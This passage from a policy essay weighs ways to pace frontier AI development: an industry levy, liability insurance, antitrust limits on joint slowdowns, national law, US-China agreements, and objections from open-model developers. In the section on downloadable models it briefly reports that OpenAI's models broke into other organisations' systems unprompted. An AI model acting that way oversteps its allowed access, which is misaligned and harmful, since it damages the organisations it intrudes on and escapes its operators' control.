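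A voluntary fund invites free riding, which American farmers have faced too. Since the 1980s, federal law has made cattle producers pay a dollar towards shared research and advertising for each animal they sell, so nobody can benefit from higher demand for beef without contributing. A similar levy on AI developers would take a short law and wouldn't require anyone to define a safe model. The fund would need independent managers, because companies that controlled the grants might avoid research that made their products look bad.

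A levy wouldn't make anyone behave more carefully, but insurance might. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, as the mutual insurer of American nuclear plants does. Premiums have to depend on each company's own risk. If five companies instead shared all losses equally, one that carelessly caused damage of 1,000 would pay only 200 rather than the full amount, so insurance would make carelessness cheaper. To assess each company's risk, the insurer needs the kind of access METR has.

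Insurers also know very little about the risks. They can price car accidents because they have seen millions of them, but no AI company has yet caused the kind of disaster that worries people most. One accident could hit many customers at once, and a large enough one would cost more than any insurer could pay. Insurance also covers only harms a court would make the company pay for. It is better suited to stolen data and damaged networks than to an engineered pandemic. If *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is right that specialised insurers need a government requirement to get started, this mechanism would need a law too.

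### What competitors may agree

American antitrust law could make a joint slowdown illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, whatever the reason for them. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are a standard example, and a pact to delay new AI models looks a lot like such an agreement.

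| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, following Felstead |
|---|---|
| A company pauses alone under public pressure | Low, because it has made no agreement |
| Each company hires the same auditor separately, and the auditor triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| Companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
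| A law requires every developer to pause | Low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. If companies commit in writing, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, they create strong evidence of an agreement.

A safety rationale may not protect the agreement under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, which fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of damages of three times the harm, and of years of litigation even if the company would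 eventually win.

Companies have much more freedom to work on safety research together. In 1984, Congress told courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures instead of condemning them automatically, and it limited damages to the actual harm for ventures that notify the government. This law probably covers a joint project to build tests, but it doesn't protect an agreement on release dates.

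On September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

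The subscribers must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, a requirement the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) because competitors often behave alike without one. Several executives praising the same essay may not be enough. But even a weak case can lead a company's lawyers to advise its executives to stop talking to executives at rival companies.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption think companies would abuse it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Once competitors may legally meet to discuss how fast to release products, it's hard to stop them from discussing prices, or from deciding that a cheaper rival's model is unsafe. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed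 guidance from regulators.

Guidance would work well for sharing warnings, tests and research, where antitrust law is probably already favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The agencies could use new guidelines to list the kinds of safety cooperation they don't intend to challenge.

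Guidance would do less for a joint slowdown, because it tells companies what federal agencies will do but doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. Those who want a slowdown can therefore choose between an exemption, which most of the surveyed experts dislike, and a law that orders companies to slow down. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A law also has the advantage over an exemption that public officials would set the terms instead of the competitors.

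### Law and international agreement

A law can bind companies that would never sign a pledge, and it can back a standards body or an insurance requirement with penalties. Existing laws mostly leave restraint to the companies, but in June 2026 Amodei told ABC News that the government should have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe technology (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). By November, he had expanded his proposals to five principles for a federal law, which include audits, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

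The US government can evidently stop a release. Parekh writes that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. But case-by-case action doesn't give companies confidence that their rivals will face the same treatment, which is what they need from a collective mechanism. A published rule would, but so far the administration has resisted making one.

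National law also has limited reach abroad, although a large market gives foreign companies a reason to follow it. A Chinese or French company would have to follow American rules to sell to American customers, but a company that didn't want those customers could ignore the rules, and Americans could still download its models. A slowdown that binds only American companies can therefore last about as long as their lead over foreign ones. Limits on chip exports may lengthen that lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep them, though they presumably also make China less interested in cooperating.

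An international agreement would deal with this, but it needs the most verification and has made the least progress. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline helps each government learn about the other's accidents but doesn't require either to slow down. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could find most of the places where companies train frontier models. But without access to the computers, they would struggle to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. An agreement on shared tests or accident reporting is easier to reach than one on speed, and would give both sides some practice in checking the other's claims.

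### The case against collective mechanisms

Rules that the leading companies help write may protect those companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve today's ranking. Hassabis's standards body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the frontier developers, who might sincerely equate safety with their own practices.

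The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as Hassabis and the state laws do in different ways. This protects a start-up with a modest model, but not one that quickly builds an excellent model, as xAI did in about two years. Only the second kind of company threatens the incumbents, but its model could be as dangerous as theirs, so an exemption would be hard to justify. It would be better to make compliance cheap for newcomers. The standards body could test their models for free and charge members according to revenue.

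Common standards can also spread mistakes. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each found faults that the other's tests had missed. If both had relied on the same official test, those faults might have gone unnoticed in every model. This supports setting a minimum standard that leaves companies free to run their own tests too, and being cautious about making any test a condition of release while the science of testing is still new. Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every quarter, which would help if the body could keep to that schedule.

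Developers of downloadable models also complain that rules for models burden those who give their work away and do little to stop criminals. The French company Mistral launched in 2023, presenting itself as an open alternative to an emerging oligopoly. That November, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI and not the models themselves. Governments ban malware, he said, but they don't regulate the programming language C just because someone could write malware in it.

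Releasing models openly has safety benefits. Anyone can study a downloaded model, and the developer can't quietly change it, as it could if the model ran on the developer's own computers. Collective rules that made open releases impossible would remove these benefits and leave the public more dependent on a few large companies.

Comparing AI models to a programming language made more sense in 2023 than it does now. C does nothing until a skilled person writes a program in it, but OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. A rule that applies only to users would also come too late for a downloadable model, because people can retrain it to remove its safeguards and the developer can't take it back. Openness about a model doesn't guarantee openness about its risks either, and Mistral itself was near the bottom of the 2025 Transparency Index.

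Mensch's argument is strongest for models well behind the frontier, where the danger is small and similar models are already on thousands of computers. For a downloadable model at the frontier, a standards body could reasonably ask more of the developer before release and much less afterwards.
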